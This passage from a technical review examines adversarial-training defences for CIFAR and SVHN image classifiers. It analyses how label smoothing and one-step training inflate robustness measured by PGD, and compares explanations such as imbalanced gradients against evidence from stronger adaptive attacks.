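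*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) objects to the order of operations. If the attack changes image $i$ by $\delta_i$ and image $j$ by $\delta_j$, the blend contains the perturbation

$$w\,\delta_i + (1-w)\,\delta_j,$$

and nothing guarantees that this is the worst perturbation for the blended image. Suppose the attack raises a colour value by 8 in one image and lowers the same value by 8 in the other. With $w = 0.7$, the blend has a change of only 3.2, and with $w = 0.5$ the two changes cancel. The paper therefore recommends making the perturbation the last step. Bunk and colleagues take a related approach and run PGD through the blending itself, so that training finds places between the images where the network's predictions are not smooth.

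The objection is correct about the blended images, but at test time an attacker perturbs ordinary ones. Training on weakly perturbed blends could still improve the network's robustness on ordinary images, though this has to be measured. A stronger attack is also less likely to undermine a method's claims if it claims only to preserve the robustness of its baseline.

### Adversarial interpolation training

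Despite the similar name, adversarial interpolation training is closer to feature scattering. Haichao Zhang, who developed feature scattering with Wang, published the method with Wei Xu in 2020. It pairs each training image $x_i$ with another image $x_j$ and perturbs $x_i$, within a small limit, so that its features become more like those of $x_j$. An image of a frog paired with one of a truck still looks like a frog, but the features the network computes for it are closer to the truck's.

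Plain mixup would now add some "truck" to the label. Zhang and Xu do the opposite and move part of the target probability to every class except the truck's. If $s$ is the share that moves and there are $K$ classes, the new target is

$$\tilde{y} = (1-s)\,y_i + s\,\frac{1-y_j}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes and $s = 0.5$, the frog's target is about 0.56, the truck's is 0, and the other eight classes get about 0.06 each. The network is trained not to shift its prediction towards the truck, and it also learns from very soft labels, as in feature scattering.

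This attack is more directly linked to misclassification than the transport distance is. If the perturbed frog's features matched the truck's exactly, the network would give both images the same label. But a small perturbation rarely brings the features that close, and the choice of partner doesn't depend on which wrong class is easiest to reach. The network may be much closer to mistaking the frog for a cat than for a truck.

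Zhang and Xu reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 23 points above the best accuracy Zhang and Wang had measured for standard adversarial training under any of their PGD attacks. The code release, *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*, includes a trained CIFAR-10 network, so other researchers could later attack the original network, not just a reconstruction.

### The argument for Adversarial Vertex Mixup

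Networks trained on PGD examples withstand attacks much better on their training images than on test images. In *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) attribute part of this gap to what they call adversarial feature overfitting, in which adversarial training makes a network discard features that would have helped it on new images.

They illustrate the idea with a toy Gaussian model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature is centred on $y$ and has little spread. The $d$ weak features are centred on $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small, and have a wide spread. An attacker can shift every feature slightly, enough to flip the sign of a weak feature's mean but not the strong feature's. Because training data are limited, $c$ of the weak features appear as reliable as the strong one by chance.

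The classifier takes a weighted sum of the features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Lee and colleagues look for the weights that minimise the variance of this sum, since they show that robust classification needs a smaller variance than ordinary classification. On the training sample, the best weight for each of the remaining $d-c$ weak features is practically zero. On the true distribution, it is

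$$\frac{c}{cd+2c+1}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $c = 4$, the solution for the training sample gives a weight of 0.2 to each of the five features that look strong and zero to the other six. The solution for the true distribution gives about 0.10 to each of the five and 0.08 to each of the other six, which halves the variance. By this standard, adversarial training reduces the weights of the weak features too far, because it drives them to zero.

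Variance is a questionable standard here, however, because spreading the weight over more weak features, which carry less signal, also lowers the average of the sum. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, the weak features have a standard deviation of 0.5, the strong one has a negligible spread, and the attacker shifts every feature by 0.12. The supposedly overfitted weights then have a robust accuracy of about 79% on the true distribution, compared with about 69% for the weights with the lowest variance. The supposedly overfitted weights also do better under any other attack strong enough to reverse the sign of the weak features' average. Adversarial training does discard features that reduce variance in the toy model, but the model doesn't show that this harms robustness.

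Lee and colleagues also offer evidence from CIFAR-10, where their standard network's accuracy under 10-step PGD began to decline after about 40,000 of 80,000 training steps. The learning rate also first drops at that point, so the timing alone doesn't identify the cause. Their own method kept improving under the same schedule.

### How the vertex and its labels work

Adversarial Vertex Mixup, or AVmixup, runs an attack on each training image as usual and obtains a perturbation $\delta$. It then extends the perturbation by a factor $\gamma$ to reach a point called the adversarial vertex, draws a weight $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and trains on a point between the image and the vertex:

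$$x_{\mathrm{av}} = x + \gamma\,\delta, \qquad \hat{x} = \alpha\,x + (1-\alpha)\,x_{\mathrm{av}}.$$

The label is a blend as well:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha\,\phi(y,\lambda_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2),$$

where $\phi(y,\lambda)$ gives the correct class a probability of $\lambda$ and divides the rest equally among the others. No second image is involved. The blend runs along a line from the image in the direction of its own adversarial example.

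For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the clean image keeps its ordinary label. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the label at the vertex gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, so it contains no information about the correct class.

Take a frog image in which one colour value is 100, and suppose the attack raises it by the full 8. The vertex then has the value 116, outside the permitted range. These are three possible training points:

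| $\alpha$ | Colour value | Target for "frog" | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $0.7\times100 + 0.3\times116 = 104.8$ | $0.7\times1 + 0.3\times0.1 = 0.73$ | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 112 | 0.325 | 0.075 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the training point is the PGD example itself, and it has the same label that feature scattering uses with a smoothing strength of 0.5. With a smaller $\alpha$, the point exceeds the limit in every colour value that the attack changed by the full 8. The network learns to lose confidence at a steady rate along the attack direction while still preferring the correct class everywhere before the vertex.

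The method adds negligible overhead because it uses the same 10-step PGD attack as the standard training that Lee and colleagues use for comparison, and the blending takes only a few lines of code.

### What AVmixup reported

Lee and colleagues compared AVmixup with standard adversarial training and with the same training on smoothed labels, where the correct class gets a target of 0.8. All the CIFAR networks are WRN-34-10s, slightly deeper than Zhang and Wang's, and the limit is again 8/255. These are the accuracies in percent:

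| Dataset and attack | Standard | Smoothed labels | AVmixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 86.9 | 87.3 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 62.7 | 66.1 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-10 | 47.7 | 53.5 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 46.3 | 50.9 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, margin-loss PGD-20 | 47.4 | 50.6 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 61.3 | 62.1 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 25.2 | 28.8 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-100, margin-loss PGD-20 | 23.0 | 26.2 | 23.5 |

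On CIFAR-10, AVmixup gains 12 points over standard training under PGD-20 but only 6 under the margin loss, and ordinary label smoothing accounts for half of those 6. On CIFAR-100, the gain of 13 points under PGD-20 almost disappears under the margin loss, where AVmixup does worse than label smoothing alone. Ten more PGD steps lower AVmixup's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 4 points, compared with about 1 for the standard network, so an attack with even more steps might have lowered it further.

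Lee and colleagues themselves point out the weak results under the margin loss. They attribute these results to training on linear blends, which they say makes a network fit the particular features it saw in training very tightly. To test this, they trained a network with mixup on images with added Gaussian noise. It correctly classified 94.9% of noisy test images and 92.6% of clean ones. They conclude that AVmixup may not withstand attacks unlike the one used in training, so they focus on PGD with cross-entropy when reporting results for this version.

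That choice is hard to justify, because the threat model doesn't limit the attacker to one loss. AVmixup's robust accuracy is therefore at most 53.6% on CIFAR-10 and 23.5% on CIFAR-100. In a separate comparison, an AVmixup network reached 58.3% under PGD-20 and TRADES reached 56.6%. AVmixup's clean accuracy was also more than 5 points higher, but Lee and colleagues report no margin-loss result for this comparison.

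AVmixup also raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 58.2% to 61.9% on SVHN, and from 13.1% to 20.3% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Both tests used only FGSM and PGD-20. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests also included black-box attacks with examples made on other networks, and AVmixup was again the most accurate. The paper reports no restarts, no targeted attacks and no attacks that query the network's outputs.

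### AVmixup with feature scattering

If AVmixup fits its training perturbations too tightly, more varied perturbations should help. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced PGD with feature scattering as the source of $\delta$. They retrained feature scattering from its released code for comparison and measured these accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin-loss PGD-20 | Margin-loss PGD-100 |
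|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 90.2 | 69.7 | 67.4 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Combination | 92.4 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 74.9 | 45.3 | 42.8 | 27.4 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Combination | 78.6 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 33.2 | 31.2 |
| SVHN | Feature scattering | 96.4 | 58.7 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| SVHN | Combination | 96.1 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 62.0 |

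Combining AVmixup with feature scattering gave 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, 12.6 points more than feature scattering alone and about 26 more than TRADES. The combination was more robust than feature scattering under every PGD attack on all three datasets, including with the margin loss, where AVmixup had previously done poorly. The retrained feature scattering network did much worse on SVHN than Zhang and Wang's original. Under a 100-step attack with the margin loss, its accuracy was 38.9%, about 12 points lower than the original's and 8 lower than their standard network's.

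When AVmixup is combined with feature scattering, $\gamma$ is 1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the vertex is the perturbed image itself. Lee and colleagues explain that feature scattering's single step tends to land on the surface of the permitted region, whereas PGD often stops inside it and needs a larger factor to cover the same space. The labels differ from those in the original AVmixup. The correct class gets a target of 0.5 on the clean image and 0.7 on the perturbed one, so the network is trained to be more confident after the perturbation than before it.

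The reported robustness on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on these two numbers:

| Correct-class target, clean image | Correct-class target, vertex | Clean | PGD-20 | Margin-loss PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 92.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92.3 | 71.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 82.3 | 71.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 92.1 | 78.7 | 63.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 93.1 | 53.4 | 56.7 |

Raising the target at the vertex from 0.3 to 0.7 increases accuracy under PGD-20 by almost 25 points and barely changes clean accuracy. The labels may remove adversarial examples, or they may make PGD miss them. Training that makes the network more confident along the perturbation also makes the loss fall in that direction, so PGD will tend to search elsewhere and may not find adversarial examples there. Lee and colleagues treat this sensitivity to the target as a weakness because it makes the method hard to tune, and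 hope that it will guide later research.

The PGD-based version is also sensitive to its settings. With $\gamma = 1$ instead of 2 and the same labels as before, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 fell to 7.4%. The standard setting reached 53.2% in that ablation but 62.7% in the main results, with the same $\gamma$ and labels. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Mixup inference

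Mixup inference, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes how a network classifies images without changing its training. It blends the input image with clean images from a dataset, runs the network on the blends and combines the predictions. If the input has a weight of 0.5, a perturbation of 8 shrinks to 4 in the blend, and a network should still recognize the diluted image if mixup has trained it on blends. Pang and colleagues claimed that this improves the robustness of networks trained with mixup and related methods. Their code includes networks trained with plain mixup and with interpolated adversarial training. However, an attacker who knows the procedure can include the blending in the attack and search for a perturbation that still works after dilution. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented mixup inference and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial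 Example Defenses* (2020), using attacks tailored to each defence.

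## Why does label smoothing make standard attacks fail?

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation training and AVmixup all train on very soft labels. In Zhang and Wang's own ablation, smoothing accounted for 33 points of feature scattering's accuracy under PGD-100. Earlier work had claimed that soft labels make a network robust, in one case even when it trains on no perturbed images.

### The claims for softened labels

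Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, trained networks on clean images and changed only the labels. They tried four ways of redistributing the probability that smoothing takes from the correct class: equally among all wrong classes, entirely to the class with the lowest logit, entirely to the wrong class with the highest logit, or mostly to the classes with low logits. They attacked small networks and a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, DeepFool (which looks for the nearest decision boundary) and Carlini and Wagner's original attack.

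Every kind of label smoothing did better than ordinary labels. On most of the set-ups that also included adversarial training with three PGD steps, smoothing beat it against all but the weakest versions of FGSM and iterative FGSM. But according to the paper's own footnote, Carlini and Wagner's attack was run for too few iterations on two set-ups, including the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and more iterations would have broken those models.

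Their explanation is that smoothing squeezes the logits together and flattens their slopes. If the logits were linear in the image, an attack that may change each colour value by $\epsilon$ could make wrong class $k$ overtake the correct class $y$ when

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_1}.$$

Label smoothing shrinks both the numerator and the denominator. Goibert and Dohmatob replace the numerator with 1, so they account only for the smaller denominator when they argue that the attack needs a larger $\epsilon$. Dividing all the logits by ten divides both parts of the fraction by ten and doesn't change the network's answer to any image, so small logits alone are not evidence of robustness.

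*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), published a year before feature scattering by the same two researchers, perturbs both the image and the label. In their tests of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, training with two large attack steps gave almost the same accuracy under PGD-20 as training with seven small ones (46.7% against 47.6%). The squared length of the loss gradient, averaged over the test images, was 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. Wang and Zhang concluded that small gradients may matter more than strong training attacks.

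To first order, the loss on a slightly changed image $x'$ with a slightly changed label $y'$ is at most

$$L(x,y) + \epsilon_x\|\nabla_x L\|_1 + \epsilon_y\|\nabla_y L\|_1,$$

where $\epsilon_x$ and $\epsilon_y$ limit the two changes. Wang and Zhang reason that training on the worst image and label lowers the slopes along with the loss, and that gradient-based attacks then struggle to find adversarial examples. This could be robustness, but it could equally be gradient masking.

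For the image, they take one attack step from a random start towards the "most confusing" class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability. For the label, they take probability from the correct class and give more of it to classes that the network finds unlikely. If $v_k = -\log p_k$ and $v_{\min}$ is the smallest such value among the wrong classes, the share of class $k$ is proportional to

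$$v_k - v_{\min} + 0.01.$$

Suppose a frog image has three wrong classes, and the network gives cat a probability of 0.1, dog 0.01 and truck 0.001. Truck then receives about 67% of the probability moved from the correct class, dog 33% and cat almost nothing. If the wrong classes are equally likely, each gets the same share, and the method reduces to ordinary label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang limit the total moved so that the correct class keeps at least nine times the probability of any other class. With equal shares, this leaves 0.5 for the correct class and about 0.056 for each of the others.

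These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, in percent. "Long" means 200 epochs instead of 100.

| Training attack | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels | Adversarial labels | Adversarial labels, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the most confusing class | 43.4 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 57.8 |
| Seven-step PGD | 47.6 | not reported | 53.2 | 57.5 |

Changing the labels adds 10 to 12 points to the one-step method, and plain smoothing accounts for most of that gain. The network that reached 57.8% was trained under the usual limit of 8/255. Networks trained under a limit of 4/255 did better, reaching 66.9% under PGD-20 when Wang and Zhang attacked them with the full 8/255. After 1,000 attack steps, these networks had an accuracy of 61.4% against the cross-entropy loss and 59.3% against the margin loss. On SVHN, the same training method reached 59.1% under PGD-100, compared with 42.1%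 for standard adversarial training.

Wang and Zhang also attacked two of their CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial examples made using other networks. These attacks were weaker than the white-box ones, which Wang and Zhang took as a sign that there was no gradient masking.

### What smoothing does to the logits

Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, so training can widen the gap without limit. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a specific, finite gap.

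Let $m_i = z_y - z_i$ be the correct class's lead over wrong class $i$. This is the margin loss with its sign reversed, calculated for one rival at a time. With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $s$, the target is $1-s+s/K$ for the correct class and $s/K$ for each wrong class. Cross-entropy against these targets is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k z_k + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The targets add up to 1, so subtracting $z_y$ from every logit changes nothing, and the loss becomes

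$$\frac{s}{K}\sum_{i\neq y} m_i + \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the leads grow. The first comes from smoothing and rises with them. The derivative with respect to one lead $m_u$ is

$$\frac{s}{K} - \frac{e^{-m_u}}{1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-m_i}} = \frac{s}{K} - p_u,$$

so the loss is lowest when every wrong class has a probability of exactly $s/K$. All the leads are then equal, and their common value is

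$$m = \ln\frac{1-s+s/K}{s/K} = \ln\Big(1+\frac{K(1-s)}{s}\Big).$$

With ten classes and $s=0.5$, this is $\ln 11$, or about 2.4.

Trained networks come close to this value. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu and colleagues derive the same loss and list the approximate range of the logits in CIFAR-10 networks with different amounts of smoothing. The distance from the bottom of the range to the top should be slightly more than the predicted lead:

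| Smoothing strength | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted lead | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| Measured range of logits | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.78 |

Without smoothing, the range is about 20.

### Where the cross-entropy gradient points

An attacker who runs PGD normally uses cross-entropy with the ordinary label, whatever labels the network had in training. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

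$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

If a network trained with $s=0.5$ meets its targets exactly, then $p_y = 0.55$ and every $p_i = 0.05$. The attack puts a weight of 0.45 on lowering the correct logit and only 0.05 on raising each wrong one. This ratio is nine to one whenever nine wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, regardless of the smoothing strength.

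This division of effort suits the task badly, because the attacker needs only one wrong class to win. Suppose that cat is the easiest class to reach. Raising a certain colour value would raise the cat logit at a rate of 4, lower each of the other eight wrong logits at a rate of 0.5, and raise the correct logit at a rate of 0.1. The effects on the wrong classes cancel, and the cross-entropy changes at a rate of

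$$-0.45\times0.1 + 0.05\times(4 - 8\times0.5) = -0.045.$$

PGD therefore lowers the colour value, even though raising it would let cat gain on the correct class at a rate of 3.9. Suppose instead that a network trained without smoothing gives the correct class 0.90, cat 0.09 and the other classes 0.01 in total. Its cross-entropy changes at a rate of about +0.35, so PGD correctly raises the colour value. An unsmoothed network often gives one wrong class much more probability than the others, and this steers the attack towards that class. Smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes equal probability.

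That can't be the only reason, because the margin loss would then solve the problem by putting equal weight on the correct class and its closest rival. It barely helped in Fu and colleagues' test, where the most heavily smoothed network classified 74.8% of images correctly under PGD-20 with cross-entropy and 74.1% with the margin loss.

### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of $\nabla z_{\max}$ and $-\nabla z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class logit and $z_y$ is the true-class logit. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out that these two parts can differ in size even though they have equal weights. If one is much larger and they point in opposite directions, the attack follows the direction of the larger one, which can be the wrong one. They call this imbalanced gradients.

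They illustrate it with a classifier that has a single input and two classes. The input starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and 2. The following values are made up, but they behave like the curves that Ma and colleagues draw:

| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct logit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong logit | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
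| Margin loss | 0.5 | −1.25 | −1.0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

At 0, moving right lowers the correct logit at a rate of 0.5 and the wrong logit at a rate of 0.25. Because the correct logit falls faster, the margin loss rises to the right, and PGD moves to 2 and stops there with the input still correctly classified. The adversarial example is at −2. To reach it, the attack has to pass −1, where the margin loss is lower than at the start.

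An attack that ignores the correct logit and only raises the wrong one goes left from the start, and it succeeds because the correct logit was misleading. In this example the correct logit rises along the way, so an attack that must lower it can't take this route.

Real images have thousands of colour values, and the two parts may agree on some and conflict on others. Ma and colleagues summarize the conflict in a number that they call the gradient imbalance ratio. They keep only the colour values where the two parts have opposite signs, and divide these into a set $A$, where $\nabla z_{\max}$ is larger, and a set $B$, where $-\nabla z_y$ is larger. Then they add up the size of the net gradient over each set:

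$$r_A = \sum_{j\in A}\Big|\frac{\partial(z_{\max}-z_y)}{\partial x_j}\Big|, \qquad r_B = \sum_{j\in B}\Big|\frac{\partial(z_{\max}-z_y)}{\partial x_j}\Big|.$$

The ratio is the larger sum divided by the smaller. Take an image with four colour values:

| Colour value | From $z_{\max}$ | From $-z_y$ | Net gradient | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | B |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | B |
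| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | left out |

Here $r_A = 0.1$ and $r_B = 0.7$, so the ratio is 7. A ratio of 1 means that neither part dominates overall.

Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ratio was much higher for some of the defences than for an undefended network or one with standard adversarial training. Ma and colleagues warn against using the ratio to measure robustness, or how much PGD overstates robustness, because the ratio describes the gradient only at the current image and can change after a few attack steps. MART and sensible adversarial training are both variants of adversarial training, and MART had the higher ratio but turned out to be more robust.

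Ma and colleagues tested this more directly by running PGD on each part of the margin loss separately, using all the CIFAR-10 test images, 20 steps and the usual perturbation limit. Against standard adversarial training, the full margin loss worked better than either part alone, as expected. Against feature scattering, bilateral adversarial training, adversarial interpolation training and sensible adversarial training, raising the highest wrong logit alone fooled the network more often than the full margin loss did.

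On these networks, attacking only the correct logit worked about as well as attacking the cross-entropy. This fits the nine-to-one weighting above, since an attack that mainly lowers the correct logit should behave much like one that only lowers it. For one image on the adversarial interpolation network, the margin loss stayed flat as the attack lowered the correct logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction, as in the one-dimensional example.

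Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is a common cause, because three of the four networks train on softened labels. They argue that smoothing trains the network to treat all the wrong classes alike. The wrong logits then change only slightly when the image changes, so the gradient of the correct logit dominates.

### Tests with and without smoothing

The published defences differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing. To test it on its own, Fu and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images with label smoothing and no adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD-20 became substantial at smoothing strengths above 0.3 and peaked at 0.9, so they used that strength in their other tests. At 0.9, the target is 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each wrong class.

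These are the accuracies in percent, with a standard adversarially trained network for comparison:

| Attack | Smoothing 0.9, no adversarial training | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD-10 | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD-20 | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD-40 | 73.15 | 51.14 |
| Margin-loss PGD-20 | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| Margin-loss PGD-20, each wrong class in turn | 25.02 | 50.34 |
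| Cross-entropy PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| Margin-loss PGD-20 from output-diversified starts | 0.15 | 49.13 |

The smoothed network is 24 points more robust than the adversarially trained one on the usual PGD-20 test, and 8 points more accurate on clean images. But its robust accuracy falls to 0.15% under an attack with output-diversified starts, which begins from points where the network's outputs have already changed in varied ways. Adversarial examples therefore exist for almost every test image, and plain PGD misses about three quarters of them. The same attack lowers the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by only about 2 points.

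It is also odd that the smoothed network's accuracy was almost 11 points higher against PGD-20 than against PGD-10. Fu and colleagues used smaller steps in PGD-20 so that both attacks could travel equally far. They suggest that larger steps help the attack escape a bad direction.

The smoothed network classified only 8.15% of PGD examples made on an undefended network correctly, while the adversarially trained network classified 85.15% correctly. These transferred examples therefore fooled the smoothed network far more often than PGD-20 did using that network's own gradients. A white-box attacker could have used the same examples, so the 75% accuracy under PGD-20 reflects a poor search by the attack rather than robustness.

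Fu and colleagues' results with Carlini and Wagner's original attack support the same conclusion. This attack measures the Euclidean length of the perturbation and can start from any image. The smoothed network's accuracy was 8.49% when the attack started from a black image and 37.83% when it started from the image under attack. For the adversarially trained network, accuracy differed by only 1 percentage point between the two starts.

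A strength of 0.9 is extreme, and none of the published defences leaves out perturbed images altogether. Ma and colleagues tested a more realistic case by training WRN-34-10 networks with and without a smoothing strength of 0.5. Their PGD is also stronger, with 100 steps and five restarts. The last column shows their margin decomposition attack, which spends its first steps on one logit alone before it turns to the full margin loss. The accuracies are in percent:

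| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 26.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clean images, smoothing | 48.09 | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Standard adversarial training | 56.88 | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Standard adversarial training, smoothing | 59.10 | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Smoothing adds 5.8 points to the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD but none under Ma and colleagues' stronger attack. They describe the change under their attack as a fall of 1%, but their figures differ by only 0.16 points, or 16 images out of 10,000. With one network of each kind, that difference is too small to show that smoothing helps or hurts. Smoothing does clearly widen the gap between the two attacks. PGD overstates accuracy by at least 0.6 points without smoothing and by at least 6.6 points with it.

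Label smoothing also raised the gradient imbalance ratio, especially for the network trained on clean images. Ma and colleagues think adversarial training partly counteracts this effect, because each training perturbation pushes an image towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the network from treating all wrong classes alike.

### Mask-AT: adversarial training built to fool PGD

Feature scattering lies between these cases because it trains on perturbed images but takes only one attack step. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) built a deliberately flawed defence of this type, called Mask-AT. It adds random noise to each training image, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to the usual limit of 8/255 and trains on it with smoothed labels.

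The noise can be much larger than the attack's limit of 8/255, reaching six times that limit (48/255) in the most striking example. If the noise moves a colour value by more than 16/255, a step of 8/255 can't bring it back inside the limit, so clipping sets it to the same edge of the allowed range whichever direction the step took. This happens to about two thirds of the colour values. Most of the training perturbation is therefore random, so there is little reason to expect the network to be robust.

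Without smoothing, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose as Naseer and colleagues increased the noise, but its accuracy under PGD-20 fell, reaching 0% at the largest noise. They then kept the noise fixed and raised only the smoothing. At a smoothing strength of 0.75, accuracy under PGD-20 was about 75%, higher than the 70.5% that Zhang and Wang had reported for feature scattering.

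They repeated the recipe on wide residual networks and tested it with their own guided attack, which gets its direction partly from a second network that has no gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 74.5% under PGD-20, 68.4% under an attack using the margin loss, and 29.7% under 50 steps of the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 41.2% under PGD-20 to 1.6% under the guided attack. Both guided-attack figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

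The effect of smoothing shrank considerably when training used ten attack steps instead of one. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' result, where smoothing made PGD overestimate robustness by about 6 points after multi-step training. Standard attacks are least reliable when one-step training is combined with heavy smoothing, as it is in both feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

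Naseer and colleagues attribute the effect to smoothing weakening the gradients that update the network, which they say makes the loss surface smooth near the training images. In their proof sketch, they claim that a prediction always differs less from a smoothed target than from an ordinary one. This isn't always true. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the difference is 0.01 with an ordinary target and 0.49 with a smoothed target of 0.5. Their experiment doesn't depend on this argument, but the cause of the effect is still unsettled.

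### The dispute over imbalance

Fu and colleagues doubt that imbalanced gradients are the cause. They object that Ma and colleagues blame label smoothing without explaining how it produces the imbalance, and they call the explanation "quite absolute". (A revised version of the paper does give the short argument about wrong classes that all look alike.)

Their own account starts from the narrow range of the logits. In their one-dimensional sketch, the logits of a smoothed and an unsmoothed network peak and dip at about the same inputs, but smoothing makes the peaks and dips smaller. The points where the correct and wrong logits cross are then further apart, and fewer of them are within the attacker's reach in the direction the gradient indicates, so the attack stops at a poor local solution. On this view, changing the starting point and step size should help the attacker more than changing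 the loss.

Their experiments support this to some extent. Switching PGD-20 from cross-entropy to the margin loss helped the attacker by less than a percentage point. The attack with output-diversified starts and the attack that targets each wrong class in turn both use a margin loss, 20 steps and about 20 restarts, yet one leaves 0.15% accuracy and the other 25.02%, so the starting point matters. Cross-entropy with automatic step sizes reduces accuracy to 6.86% without rebalancing the loss.

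The small difference between cross-entropy and the full margin loss isn't evidence against imbalanced gradients, because under that theory the full margin loss itself misdirects the attack. Trying each wrong class in turn doesn't test the theory either, since the attack still tries to lower the correct logit, which is what would misdirect it. Running plain PGD on the wrong logit alone against the smoothed network, with the same steps and starts, would be a more informative test, but Fu and colleagues don't report one. Ma and colleagues ran that comparison on released defences, where the results favoured their explanation. But their test with and without smoothing used the full margin decomposition attack, which also takes larger steps than their PGD, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

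The explanations may also describe the same failure. In both one-dimensional examples, the attack lowers the correct logit and ends up on the wrong side. A different start or a large step can move it to a point where the gradients agree. Ma and colleagues found that, for five images from the adversarial interpolation network, output-diversified starts reduced the imbalance in their two opening steps, but it fluctuated strongly afterwards. Purely random restarts seem less useful. On three of the released defences, 100 random restarts lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

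Fu and colleagues say they haven't found out why smoothing changes the network in this way. There is strong evidence that smoothing can greatly inflate accuracy under PGD, but weaker evidence for any one mechanism.

### Sensible adversarial training

The effect can also occur without smoothed labels. Sensible adversarial training, a method by Kim and Wang, uses ordinary labels but stops the training attack on each image once the loss passes a threshold, for example when the probability of the correct class has fallen to 0.7.

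*Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) uses points in a square to illustrate why a classifier shouldn't have to resist every permitted perturbation. The true class changes at $x_1 = 0.5$, and the best ordinary classifier puts its boundary there and makes no errors on clean points. If the attacker can move points by $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ below 1/4, standard robust training moves the boundary to $0.5-\epsilon$, which protects the more common class but misclassifies some clean points from the rarer one. If the common class makes up a share $p$ of the points, the shift lowers clean accuracy by $2(1-p)\epsilon$, or 8 percentage points when $p=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.1$.

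The shifted boundary also creates new vulnerabilities. A point at 0.35 is more than 0.1 from the true border, so no permitted change alters its true class. But it is only 0.05 from the classifier's boundary at 0.4, so an attacker can push it across. Under sensible robustness, the classifier has to resist attacks only where the best ordinary classifier would, and errors near the true border are acceptable. In theory, then, clean accuracy and this kind of robustness improve together.

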